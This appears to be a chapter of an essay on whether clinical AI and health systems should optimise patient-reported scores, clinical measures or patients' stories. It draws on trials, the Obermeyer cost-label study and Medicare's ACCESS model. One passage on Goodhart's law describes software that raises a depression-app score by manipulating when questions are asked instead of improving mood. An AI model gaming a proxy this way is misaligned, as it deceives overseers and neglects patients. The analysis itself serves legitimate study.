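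Scores can also reveal injustice that individual stories might hide. Because thousands of people had answered the same nine questions, Pierson's team could show that Black patients had worse knee pain than their X-ray grades implied. Any one patient's story of being disbelieved would have been easy to dismiss as an exception. Critics of scores have good reason to want this kind of evidence, and they can't get it by treating every account as unique.

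It therefore makes sense to use scores and stories for different tasks. Sharing out operations, auditing hospitals and detecting discrimination all require comparable scores. When a doctor and patient choose among treatments already available to the patient, they don't need to compare the patient with anyone else, so the story can have much more influence. The tasks overlap when a story contains a fact that affects priority, such as that the patient is the only carer for a disabled child. A fair system would then include a question about caring responsibilities for everyone on the waiting list, so that priority didn't depend on who happened to mention them.

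### Stories in the health record

Listening to a patient's story takes time, and *The paradox of artificial intelligence (AI) and narrative-based medicine* (Ghenimi, Govender and Moodley, 2025) lists time constraints among the difficulties of combining the two. Charon argued in 2001 that shorter appointments made narrative skill more necessary, because doctors had to reach an understanding faster. Another solution is for someone other than the doctor to collect the story once and put it in the electronic health record, where the whole team can read it.

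Coats and colleagues have tested this in a series of small studies. In one, they collected stories from 20 seriously ill people in hospital and added them to the records. They found that the method was feasible, that all 20 patients found it acceptable, and that nurses could use it. One unit's manager began reading the stories aloud to her staff at shift change. The ethics consultation about the man and his daughters also came from this study, so in at least one case a story in the record changed how staff understood a patient.

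The 2023 paper describes a planned version, run entirely online, for people about to have their first appointment at a palliative care clinic. Each patient has a 60 to 90 minute video interview, and their clinician gets an email when the story is in the record. The researchers emailed 189 patients and enrolled their target of 20, along with seven clinicians. The paper is a protocol, so it reports recruitment but not whether patients benefited. The study has no comparison group, so even a clear improvement could have come from the palliative care patients were starting at the same time.

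The researchers measured the effects with patient-reported questionnaires before the interview, a day or two after it and again after the clinic visit. This need not conflict with the argument for stories, since a score can show whether a group of patients is less distressed even if it can't capture what their illness means. But the argument also implies, more specifically, that clinicians who have read a patient's story will sometimes choose differently. Coats and colleagues cite research on "contextual errors", which are poor treatment decisions made because clinicians overlook a patient's circumstances. A trial could randomly assign clinicians to see the story or the ordinary record alone, then count these errors in each group.

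## The case that patients' accounts are not the final word

In research on contextual errors, the clinician is the one who makes the mistake. Defenders of the fourth position point out that patients make mistakes too, and that measurements often reveal them. High blood pressure, for example, usually causes no symptoms until it has caused damage, so a doctor who relied only on how people felt would miss most cases.

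Critics of self-reports make three claims, and each needs its own evidence. A patient can misjudge how she is doing now. She can mispredict how she will feel later, for instance after an amputation. She can also lower her expectations to fit bad conditions, and then sincerely report being content with a life she has good reason to complain about. A patient who makes either of the first two mistakes may still know what she values, but a critic who makes the third claim is questioning the values themselves.

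### Feeling better and breathing better

The clearest evidence of misjudgement comes from an asthma trial that Michael Wechsler and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011. On separate visits, 39 patients received an inhaler containing albuterol (a drug that opens the airways), a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture or no treatment. The amount of air they could blow out in one second rose by about 20% with albuterol and by about 7% with each of the others. Yet they reported similar improvement with albuterol (50%), the placebo inhaler (45%) and sham acupuncture (46%), and less with no treatment (21%).

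Software that maximised reported relief would have had almost no basis for choosing the real drug. This is a strong argument for keeping lung function in the objective, because narrowed airways can kill someone who feels fine. But the patients weren't wrong about their relief, and would have been wrong only if they had concluded that their airways were open.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about whole populations in the *British Medical Journal* in 2002. People in Kerala, which had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, reported much more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were far shorter. Sen argued that more schooling and medical care helped Keralans recognise illnesses that people in Bihar took for granted. A government that allocated clinics by self-reported illness would therefore favour Kerala, even though Bihar needed them more.

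The case for trusting measurements over patients' accounts is strongest in cases like these. Nearly everyone wants to breathe and stay alive, and people can't reliably sense how well their lungs are working or how long they will live. The case is weaker when the dispute is about how good life is with a condition, since the patient is the one living with it.

### What healthy people expect of illness

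*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* describes impact bias, the usual error in predicting feelings. People generally know whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they overestimate how strongly and for how long they will feel it. This matters in medicine because patients often have to choose between health states they have never experienced.

*Decision-making strategies* gives two examples, using a utility scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. Dialysis patients rated their lives at 0.56, while healthy people estimated 0.39. People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that empties the bowel into a bag, rated theirs at 0.92, while people without one estimated 0.80. Someone with bowel cancer who refuses surgery because she dreads the bag may be underestimating how good life with a colostomy can be, and hearing from people who have one would help her.

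The choice of figure also affects health budgets. Ten years on dialysis are worth 5.6 years of full health by the patients' figure and 3.9 by the healthy people's. A transplant that replaced those ten years with ten healthy ones would therefore gain 4.4 years of full health by the patients' figure and 6.1 by the healthy people's. Using the healthy people's figure makes curing kidney failure look more valuable and keeping someone with kidney failure alive look less valuable.

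*The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) gave this kind of disagreement its best-known name. Albrecht and Devlieger held semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would consider their daily lives undesirable. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that quality of life, whether good or poor, depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people and the surroundings.

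Nearly half of this group did not call their lives good or excellent, so disabled people don't simply report contentment whatever happens to them. That makes the favourable reports more believable. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86% of people paralysed by high spinal injuries rated their quality of life as average or better. This figure is higher, but "average or better" is an easier standard to meet, and the source is a list compiled by the campaign group Not Dead Yet, which had a case to make. Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, rejected the idea that there was a paradox. The finding is paradoxical only to someone who already believes that a life with a serious disability must be a bad one.

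### Who is mistaken?

If healthy people and patients disagree about a condition, either group could be wrong. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles on the question and found similar objections to both groups' judgements: healthy people focus on what illness takes away, forget the parts of life it leaves alone and underestimate how well people adapt, while patients may be in denial or may no longer remember full health.

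Patients adapt in very different ways. In one of the articles, a paralysed former cyclist takes up wheelchair exercise, and other people become more skilful with the abilities they still have. These changes make life better, so a healthy person who ignores them is missing a fact. Other patients come to expect less, which raises their rating of their own well-being without giving them anything more to enjoy.

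Some evidence suggests that patients and the public rate health states differently because healthy people misjudge them. *Decision-making strategies* cites research in which the gap shrank when people thought about how they might adapt. But Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, argue that measurement methods probably cause most of the gap. According to *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a meta-analysis found that patients and the public valued hypothetical states almost identically, but that patients gave higher values when they rated their own health. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes two meta-analyses that reached different conclusions, and the larger and more recent one found a difference.

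Helgesson and colleagues concluded that patients are the more accurate source overall, because they know what the condition is like, but did not consider the question settled. They also answered the suspicion that patients exaggerate to get treatment, noting that patients often rate their health higher than the public would, which weakens their claim to treatment.

Patients don't always err towards pessimism. *Divergent directions of bias* describes how patients choosing between kinds of dialysis think about medical effectiveness and underestimate the inconvenience and discomfort of years of treatment. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people predicted the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration, and intensity was the feature they said they relied on. A doctor therefore can't assume that a frightened patient is too pessimistic.

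Doctors mispredict patients' feelings as well. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* describes two equally effective drug schedules for kidney cancer. One gave treatment in ten-day blocks with two-month breaks between them, and the other gave all thirty days in a row. Patients preferred the second schedule, to get the suffering over with, but their doctors refused to switch because they thought it inhumane to give patients no rest.

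### A score that rises while the body stays the same

When people adapt, the meaning of their answers can change, which researchers call response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes its three parts. Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard. For example, someone who rates their chronic back pain at 5 out of 10 might rate the same pain at 3 after the far worse pain of a kidney stone. Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life matters to the person. Reconceptualisation is a change in how the person defines what they are rating.

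The three can add up. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair after a spinal injury rates two areas of her life and gives each a weight, as in the individualised questionnaire. Her body and her wheelchair stay the same throughout, and the numbers are invented.

| What has changed | Getting around (rating, share) | Family (rating, share) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30, 60% | 80, 40% | 50 |
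| She compares herself with other wheelchair users, not with her old self (recalibration) | 50, 60% | 80, 40% | 62 |
| Family comes to matter more to her (reprioritisation) | 50, 30% | 80, 70% | 71 |
| "Getting around" now means reaching places, not walking (reconceptualisation) | 80, 30% | 80, 70% | 80 |

Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any change in a score that is not fully explained by a change in the thing being measured. By this definition, the rise from 50 to 80 is misleading if the questionnaire was meant to measure her physical function. If it was meant to measure how well her life is going by her own standards, at least the part of the rise that comes from her new priorities may be a real improvement. In either case, a hospital would be wrong to credit its physiotherapy programme with all 30 points.

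Researchers can look for recalibration with a then-test, in which patients later rate their earlier state again. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a man called Bill, who rates his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after it. When he sees the two scores together, he decides that the first should have been 6. His pain fell by three points according to the original scores, but by only one according to the revised score. The revised score isn't necessarily right, because Bill may not remember the earlier pain well.

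Response shift seems to be common but usually modest. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) found that 130 of 150 studies had detected some, though they found only 793 (16.3%) of the 4,868 separate effects they tested for. Median effect sizes for recalibration were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small, and those for reprioritisation and reconceptualisation rarely exceeded 0.15. Effect sizes varied widely, so a small median doesn't rule out a large shift in a particular patient.

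Interviews show more of what happens in such cases. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 studies that used them. In a study of stem-cell transplant recipients, 15 (54%) had changed their idea of a good quality of life, and some called theirs good "considering what they'd been through". Sixteen (57%) had new priorities, with work, money and a tidy house mattering less and family and friends more. Men treated for prostate cancer readily described urinary, bowel and sexual problems when asked about them, but left them out when rating their general health because they didn't count them as health. Software trained on the general rating would have missed these problems.

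People starting dialysis adjusted their standards and decided that life on dialysis was worth living. As their health declined, some decided that it no longer was, and chose to stop treatment and die. These patients had adapted a great deal but could still tell when their lives had become too bad, which counts against treating every adapted patient as unable to judge their own well-being.

### Adaptive preferences

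Philosophers have a more troubling version of the worry about lowered expectations. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit their options without their noticing. His example was the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want different things. If wants can shrink in this way, a government could satisfy more of people's wants by making their prospects worse.

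In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen thought they had learned not to see their condition as something to complain of. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and had not considered their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to compare their experiences. Both concluded that a society should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can be well nourished, as well as by how satisfied they are.

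The same problem can arise in a clinic. An old man who has always heard that pain is part of ageing may rate his hip as "fine" and never find out that he could have it replaced. If software gave priority to patients with the worst self-reported scores, people who had learned to put up with pain would wait longest.

Elizabeth Barnes gives the best-known reply on behalf of disabled people in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016). To dismiss someone's contentment as adaptive, a critic must show that what the person has settled for is worse than what they lack. But the critic and the disabled person disagree about whether disability makes a life worse. The argument is circular if the critic assumes that it does, explains away disabled people's testimony as adaptation, and then cites the lack of good testimony to the contrary. The same reasoning would allow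 a hostile society to disregard gay people who said they were glad to be gay. Barnes also sees a form of epistemic injustice in such dismissals, since disabled people lose credibility on the subject they know best.

Barnes's reply doesn't show that every contented report is reliable. The critic has independent evidence that the women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off, because malnutrition weakens people and shortens their lives, and the women themselves changed their minds when they learned of alternatives. The old man might also change his mind if his doctor told him about hip replacements. By contrast, many people who became disabled as adults know what they have lost and still say that their lives are good. Barnes limits her argument to physical disability, and she allows that a disability can make some parts of a life worse without making the whole life worse.

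A reasonable test is therefore whether the patient still holds their view after getting good information and a real offer of an alternative. A doctor can apply this test only by talking to the patient, and may find that the patient was right.

### Value judgements inside objective measures

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) that a science of well-being can't avoid relying on outcomes that depend on someone's opinion. Its hypotheses are what she calls mixed claims, which are claims about cause and effect where the definition of at least one variable rests on a value judgement. Researchers can test whether longer commutes reduce well-being, for example, but first they have to decide what counts as well-being, and they can't decide that from data alone.

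The same is true of many clinical outcomes. A walking test measures distance accurately, but a researcher who uses it to measure how well people are living assumes that walking somewhere is better than getting there in a wheelchair. Survival at 90 days is a fact, but the AI Clinician's designers made a value judgement when they gave every survivor the same reward. People who choose a measure are therefore also choosing between theories of well-being, even if they have never heard of the theories.

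Alexandrova wants researchers to state the value judgements they rely on, check whether people disagree about them, and include those affected in the discussion, but she doesn't conclude that such research is mere opinion. Lung function would be easy to justify as a target for asthma treatment because hardly anyone disputes that open airways are good. A single "quality of life" score with fixed weights would need much more defence. On this view, measured outcomes can show that patients are wrong about their lung function, but someone who uses them to correct patients' judgements of how well their lives are going favours one set of values over another.

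### When personalising care backfires

Even if patients are the authorities on their own values, they may choose badly when acting on them. Tuncalp, Ibrahim and colleagues study this possibility in *Shared Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality*, using a mathematical model in which both doctors and patients make errors.

The model has two treatments, A and B, and two outcomes. A is better on average for the first outcome and B for the second. Two types of patient differ in the weight $w_i$ they put on the first outcome, and each patient's utility is the weighted sum of the two outcomes. B is better for the average patient, so standard care gives everyone B. Care can become more personal in two ways. Doctors can predict outcomes for each individual, but their information is noisy and they may trust it too much. Patients can choose for themselves, but a random error distorts how good each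 treatment looks to them.

If nobody makes errors, neither kind of personalisation can lower average utility. With errors, suppose that patients choose using average outcomes. Let $\Delta_i$ be the true advantage of A over B for type $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the size of that type's errors. The chance that such a patient chooses A is $\Phi(\Delta_i/\sigma_i)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If a share $p$ of patients belongs to type 1, the average gain over standard care is

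$$p\,\Delta_1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_1}{\sigma_1}\right)+(1-p)\,\Delta_2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_2}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

Of the two epilepsy drugs, drug A is better by 0.16 for patients who give seizure control a weight of 0.8, and worse by 0.12 for those who give it a weight of 0.4. Suppose that 30% of patients are in the first group.

| Size of patients' errors ($\sigma$) | First group choosing A (right for them) | Second group choosing A (wrong for them) | Average gain over giving everyone B |
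|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | +0.048 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 27% | +0.015 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 41% | −0.004 |

When the errors are largest, patients would do better on average if nobody asked them. Tuncalp and colleagues prove that this happens whenever errors are large enough compared with the difference between the two types. But at an error size of 0.5, letting patients choose raises the first group's average utility by 0.10 and lowers the second group's by about 0.05. Standard care gives every patient in the first group the wrong drug, but it produces higher average utility overall because the second group is larger.

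Individual predictions can also lead to worse treatment choices. If patients differ little in how they respond to treatment, a doctor who trusts a noisy test too much will sometimes move a patient off the better drug. The harm is greatest when patients differ moderately. A patient with a strong preference might choose correctly from the averages, then change her mind because of a faulty prediction. Patients with weak preferences have more to gain from individual predictions, since the averages don't clearly favour either treatment for them.

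This is a useful warning to anyone who thinks that more personal care must be better. But the proof concerns an imagined clinic and uses no patient data, so it can't show how often real clinics meet these conditions. The model treats each patient's weights as fixed, which leaves out values that patients form in conversation. It also assumes that errors are random, although a doctor's pressure or a badly worded leaflet would push many patients the same way, and it gives choosing no value in itself. Above all, it compares each choice with the patient's true weights, which nobody in a real clinic can look up. An outsider who sees a patient choose A can't tell from the model whether she made an error or belongs to the first group.

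*Partial Personalization of Medical Treatment Decisions* (Weyant and Brandeau, 2022) found a related danger in a model of antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia. An existing method for personalising treatment, given only some of the patients' preferences about benefits and side effects, lowered average results by 0.04 quality-adjusted life-years per patient (95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.06), or about two weeks of full health, compared with no personalisation. A system might know, for example, that a patient hates gaining weight but not that she fears a relapse much more. With the same incomplete preferences, a method designed to avoid this problem improved results by 0.01 (0.00 to 0.03). Weyant and Brandeau too assumed that utilities add up in a simple way. But the harm came from how the first method handled incomplete information, and the second method avoided it without ignoring what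 patients wanted.

### From questioning to overriding

A known source of error is a good reason to ask a patient more questions. If her lung function is poor and she says she feels well, the doctor should show her the reading. If she refuses a colostomy, the doctor can tell her how people who have one rate their lives. Software could help by pointing out such conflicts to both of them, as long as it keeps her report next to the measurement and doesn't replace one with the other.

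To override the patient, the doctor would have to show that this patient is mistaken, that the alternative judgement is more reliable on this point, and that being right entitles someone else to decide. Showing that patients in general make mistakes would not be enough. Helgesson and colleagues make a similar distinction about health policy, where the people who can value a condition most accurately need not be the people who should decide how to spend public money on it. In many countries, an adult who understands the decision can legally refuse treatment even if the refusal is unwise. A doctor can sometimes justify overriding a patient, for example when the patient is too confused to understand the choice or could infect others.

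Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, study a planner who can restrict people's choices for their own good. They show that the best policy depends on people's preferences together with how likely people with each preference are to choose badly. So even a hospital that cared only about results would have to learn what its patients value, mostly by asking them, before taking a decision away from them.

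## Whether pursuing a measured outcome harms what it stands for

A hospital can ask its patients what they value and still work towards survival, blood sugar or a questionnaire score, hoping that what they value will improve too. Whether it does matters to all four positions. PROMs lose much of their appeal as targets if pursuing a score makes it a worse measure. Patients who weigh predicted outcomes and doctors who use measurements to correct patients both need those measures to mean what they seem to mean. Defenders of illness stories expect problems, but they have mostly argued for this view without testing it.

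### Two ways a proxy fails

Some proxies are poor measures even if nobody acts on them. If a clinic judged how ill people were by how many appointments they made, it would overlook a sick cleaner who can't take time off work.

Other proxies work well until someone tries to improve the numbers. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. For example, the time patients spend in an emergency department is a fair sign of how well it runs. But managers who must get everyone out within four hours can keep patients waiting in ambulances outside, so that the clock starts later.

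The same thing can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose the score on a depression app is

$$S=H+G$$

where $H$ is the real improvement in the patient's mood and $G$ is anything that improves the answers without improving the mood, such as asking on a Saturday morning. While nobody is trying to raise $S$, $G$ varies more or less at random and $S$ follows $H$ fairly well. Now suppose that an hour of therapy adds one point to $H$, while an hour spent adjusting when the app asks its questions adds two points to $G$. Software that maximises $S$ will put every hour into the timing, because nothing in the score distinguishes the two kinds of point.

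Designers can replace a proxy that was always poor with a better one. That isn't enough under Goodhart's law, because the better proxy may also become a poor measure once it is optimised.

### Heartbeats, blood sugar and blood pressure

Doctors learned about bad targets long before AI. In the 1980s they often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well by the accepted measure. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of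 ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Extra heartbeats predicted death, but they were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than the cause of the deaths, and the drugs that reduced them could set off fatal rhythms. Software trained to reduce extra beats would have recommended these drugs, and it would have appeared correct on any test that counted those beats.

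The ACCORD trial, published in 2008, tested lowering a different marker further than usual. It enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed to get half of them below 6.0% on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar over about three months, and the other half to between 7.0% and 7.9%. The groups reached 6.4% and 7.5%. Patients in the intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, but 257 died, compared with 203 under standard treatment (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of three and a half years.

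Nobody is sure what caused the extra deaths. A later analysis by Matthew Riddle and colleagues (2010) found them mainly among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c had stayed above 7%, so very low blood sugar alone doesn't seem to explain them. Doctors may have kept adding treatment because these patients' HbA1c wasn't falling. If so, software that raises the dose until a patient reaches a target could cause similar harm, since it would give the most treatment to the patients who respond least.

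About 2,000 ACCORD participants completed quality-of-life questionnaires, but their answers didn't reveal the danger of intensive treatment. The two groups' scores hardly differed, and satisfaction with treatment rose slightly more in the intensive group. A difference of one percentage point in the death rate barely changes survivors' average answers, so a system that used only patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) would have missed it too.

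These trials don't show that doctors should stop pursuing numbers, because in other trials doing so helped patients. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study compared two groups of people newly diagnosed with diabetes, whose HbA1c averaged 7.0% and 7.9% over ten years. The group with the lower average had 25% less damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. An even better example is the SPRINT trial (2015), which enrolled 9,361 people with high blood pressure and a raised risk of heart disease but no diabetes. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. After about three years, 155 people had died in the first group and 210 in the second. The lower target also caused more fainting and kidney injury, but patients' reports of their physical and mental health were similar in the two groups.

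Lowering blood pressure probably works better than suppressing extra heartbeats because high pressure itself damages the heart and brain. But doctors in the 1980s also had a plausible theory about extra beats, and they discovered their mistake only because researchers counted deaths in a trial.

### Paying family doctors for targets

In these trials, doctors had no financial reason to make the numbers look good. Britain gave family doctors one in 2004 with the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to about a quarter of a practice's income depend on 146 indicators. Many were clinical, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was below a set level.

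Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009) followed care for asthma, diabetes and heart disease in 42 English practices from 1998 to 2007. Quality was already improving before a scheme began paying practices for meeting quality targets. Improvement sped up for asthma and diabetes when payments began, then slowed once practices had reached the thresholds for full payment. For patients with asthma or heart disease, the parts of care that were not tied to payments got worse. Patients also became less likely to see the same doctor each time. Their ratings of how doctors behaved towards them did not change significantly.

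Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared deaths in Britain from the conditions the scheme covered with deaths in a weighted combination of similar countries. The scheme was associated with 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people (95% confidence interval from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more). It may have prevented some deaths, but despite all the money spent, the gain was too small or too slow to show clearly.

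Designers of clinical AI could copy the scheme's rule on exclusions. Doctors could remove a patient from the calculation if the target was unsuitable or if the patient, once informed, declined the treatment, so a refusal didn't cost the doctor money. Tim Doran and colleagues (2008) found that practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients, with little sign of widespread abuse. The rule gave patients only a limited say, but they had less under the AI Clinician, whose reward counted only survival.

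### Spending as a measure of need

The best-known proxy failure in medical AI also happened without cheating. American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing support. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and it did not use race as an input.

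The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

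The researchers then trained three models on the same inputs and changed only the label:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with the manufacturer. At the same score, Black patients had been sicker than white patients. On a national sample of 3.7 million patients, a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess illness by 84%. In their 2021 guide for health organisations, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, they reported similar mismatches between label and purpose in other tools they had reviewed. In 2024 an American federal rule required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such software.

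Like the knee pain study, this suggests that a better label can fix clinical AI. But the better label here was a count of diagnoses, and a patient who never sees a doctor has none. Financial incentives can also distort the count, even if it corrects the fault in the original label. *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment* (2025) describes how insurers and medical groups that are paid more for sicker patients can influence which diagnoses go into the record.

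The same paper proposes relying less on diagnoses and more on what people say about their health in existing surveys, which are harder to manipulate. That supports the first position, but the advantage probably depends on who runs the survey as well as who answers it. Answers may not stay reliable when the organisation being paid collects them.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

The United States has begun a large experiment in tying payment to patients' outcomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. On 5 July 2026 it launched the ACCESS model, which it plans to run for ten years. Organisations that treat chronic conditions with technology, such as apps, remote monitoring and AI-guided exercise, receive a fixed sum per patient and lose part of it if too few patients improve. The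 rules are in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*.

| Track | Results that count towards payment | Collected but not scored at first |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic risk | Blood pressure, cholesterol, weight, HbA1c | None |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease | The same four | Kidney tests, for some patients |
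| Chronic muscle and joint pain | One pain and function questionnaire, chosen by where it hurts | Patient's overall impression of change |
| Depression and anxiety | PHQ-9 (depression) and GAD-7 (anxiety) questionnaires | Disability questionnaire; overall impression of change |

Two of the four tracks tie payment to patients' reports, and the other two tie it only to bodily measurements. In those two, a woman whose new blood-pressure pills make her dizzy cannot report it in any scored outcome. In the pain and depression tracks, each patient also says at the end of the year whether they are better or worse overall. This is the closest question in the scheme to how life is going. Payment does not depend directly on the answers, which CMS will use to work out how large a change in the other scores patients find meaningful.

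Each target is relative to the patient's starting point. Someone with a systolic pressure of 160 succeeds by reaching 150 or getting below 130, and fails at 151. In a webinar, CMS described the minimum improvement as a clinically meaningful change, not the patient's ultimate goal.

CMS pays up to half of the annual sum during the year and withholds the rest. It then calculates the share of patients who met every required target. In an organisation's first year, the fraction of the full sum that it keeps, unless another deduction is larger, is

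$$\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{\text{share meeting every target}}{0.5}\right)\right)$$

TechTarget's *Will ACCESS move the needle on tech-enabled chronic care?* (2026) gives the lowest first-year rate as $180 per patient. At that rate, an organisation with 100 patients gets $14,400 if 40 succeed and $14,760 if 41 do, so each extra success is worth $360, twice the annual fee per patient. But successes beyond the fiftieth earn nothing more, and the payment stops falling once there are fewer than 25, although CMS can expel an organisation that does badly.

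An organisation that sought to maximise its payments would concentrate on patients just short of their targets and neglect those far from them. The cap on payments also has a benefit. Once half its patients meet their targets, the organisation loses no money if the rest miss theirs, so it can accept the choice of a man who would rather keep his present weight than give up family meals. But the payment data do not distinguish him from a patient whom the organisation has failed.

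Another deduction applies if more than 10% of patients start certain services elsewhere for the same condition, such as a new assessment with a physiotherapist. This rule prevents Medicare from paying twice. But a patient who gives up on an exercise app and finds a physiotherapist may have found that the app didn't help, and the rule gives the organisation a financial reason to discourage her from switching.

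By September 2026, 160 organisations had joined ACCESS, according to Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* (2026), and about three-quarters of Medicare patients qualified for at least one track. New tracks for heart failure, the lung disease COPD, addiction and quitting tobacco will start in spring 2027. National Law Review's *ACCESS Model* (2026) reports that a second group of organisations can begin on 1 January 2027. In late November CMS was still writing to patients about the scheme, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice for community pharmacists. The first patients won't complete their twelve months until July 2027, so nobody yet knows how the scores will change.

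### When money depends on a patient's answers

A questionnaire score can easily improve without the patient improving. People tend to sign up for help when their pain is at its worst, so many will feel better a year later whatever anyone does. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that participating organisations collect the starting scores themselves, so an organisation could strengthen this effect by measuring the starting score on a bad day. Just before the final questionnaire, a friendly coach could also remind patients how far they have come. Some patients will give generous answers simply because they like the coach.

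CMS has closed off some of these routes. Organisations can't change the wording or order of the questions or preselect an answer, and they must keep records of how they collected each score. For blood pressure, CMS requires readings to come directly from a validated cuff and doesn't allow manual entry. It can't do the equivalent for pain, because an auditor can confirm which score a patient entered but not whether it matches her pain.

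The nearest evidence on gaming comes from other settings. In the 1990s Maine's contracts with addiction clinics tied funding to results such as whether clients had stopped using drugs by the time they left. Yujing Shen (2003) compared clients covered by the contracts with others at the same clinics whose care was paid for separately by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. After the change, the chance that a client covered by a contract was among the most severe users fell by 7%. The clinics appear to have improved their results partly by treating people who were easier to help. ACCESS gives its organisations a similar reason to choose easier patients, though they may exclude patients only for safety reasons.

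Scores can also shift when the patient's own money is at stake. Ian Harris and colleagues (2005) combined 129 studies of surgery, covering 20,498 patients, and found that those with a compensation claim had 3.79 times the odds of an unsatisfactory result (95% confidence interval 3.28 to 4.37). Many of the studies judged results partly by what patients said. The difference does not prove that patients lied, since people hurt at work may have more serious injuries or harder jobs to return to, and fighting a claim is stressful. In ACCESS, the money goes to the organisation, so the pressure would be towards better scores.

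A programme in Washington State had better results. Jürgen Unützer and colleagues (2012) studied 7,941 patients with depression, mostly on low incomes, at community clinics. The programme began tying part of each clinic's payment to good care, such as contacting patients promptly and consulting a psychiatrist about those who weren't improving. The typical time for a patient's PHQ-9 score to fall by half then dropped from 64 weeks to 25. There was no control group, so other changes may have helped. The payment depended mainly on what clinics did rather than on the score, so they had little reason to tamper with it. This suggests using a PROM to check on care while paying for something else, at least where good care is easy to define.

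### Making a proxy harder to spoil

ACCESS uses several measures, which helps because a trick that lowers one number may not lower the others. But requiring success on all of them makes the test much harder. If 80% of patients met each of four targets, and success on one were unrelated to success on another, only 41% would meet all four ($0.8^4$). A patient who takes three treatments but refuses a statin because it makes her legs ache could also be counted as a complete failure. Even together, blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and HbA1c don't measure dizziness, so adding more measures of the same kind would still leave out something patients care about.

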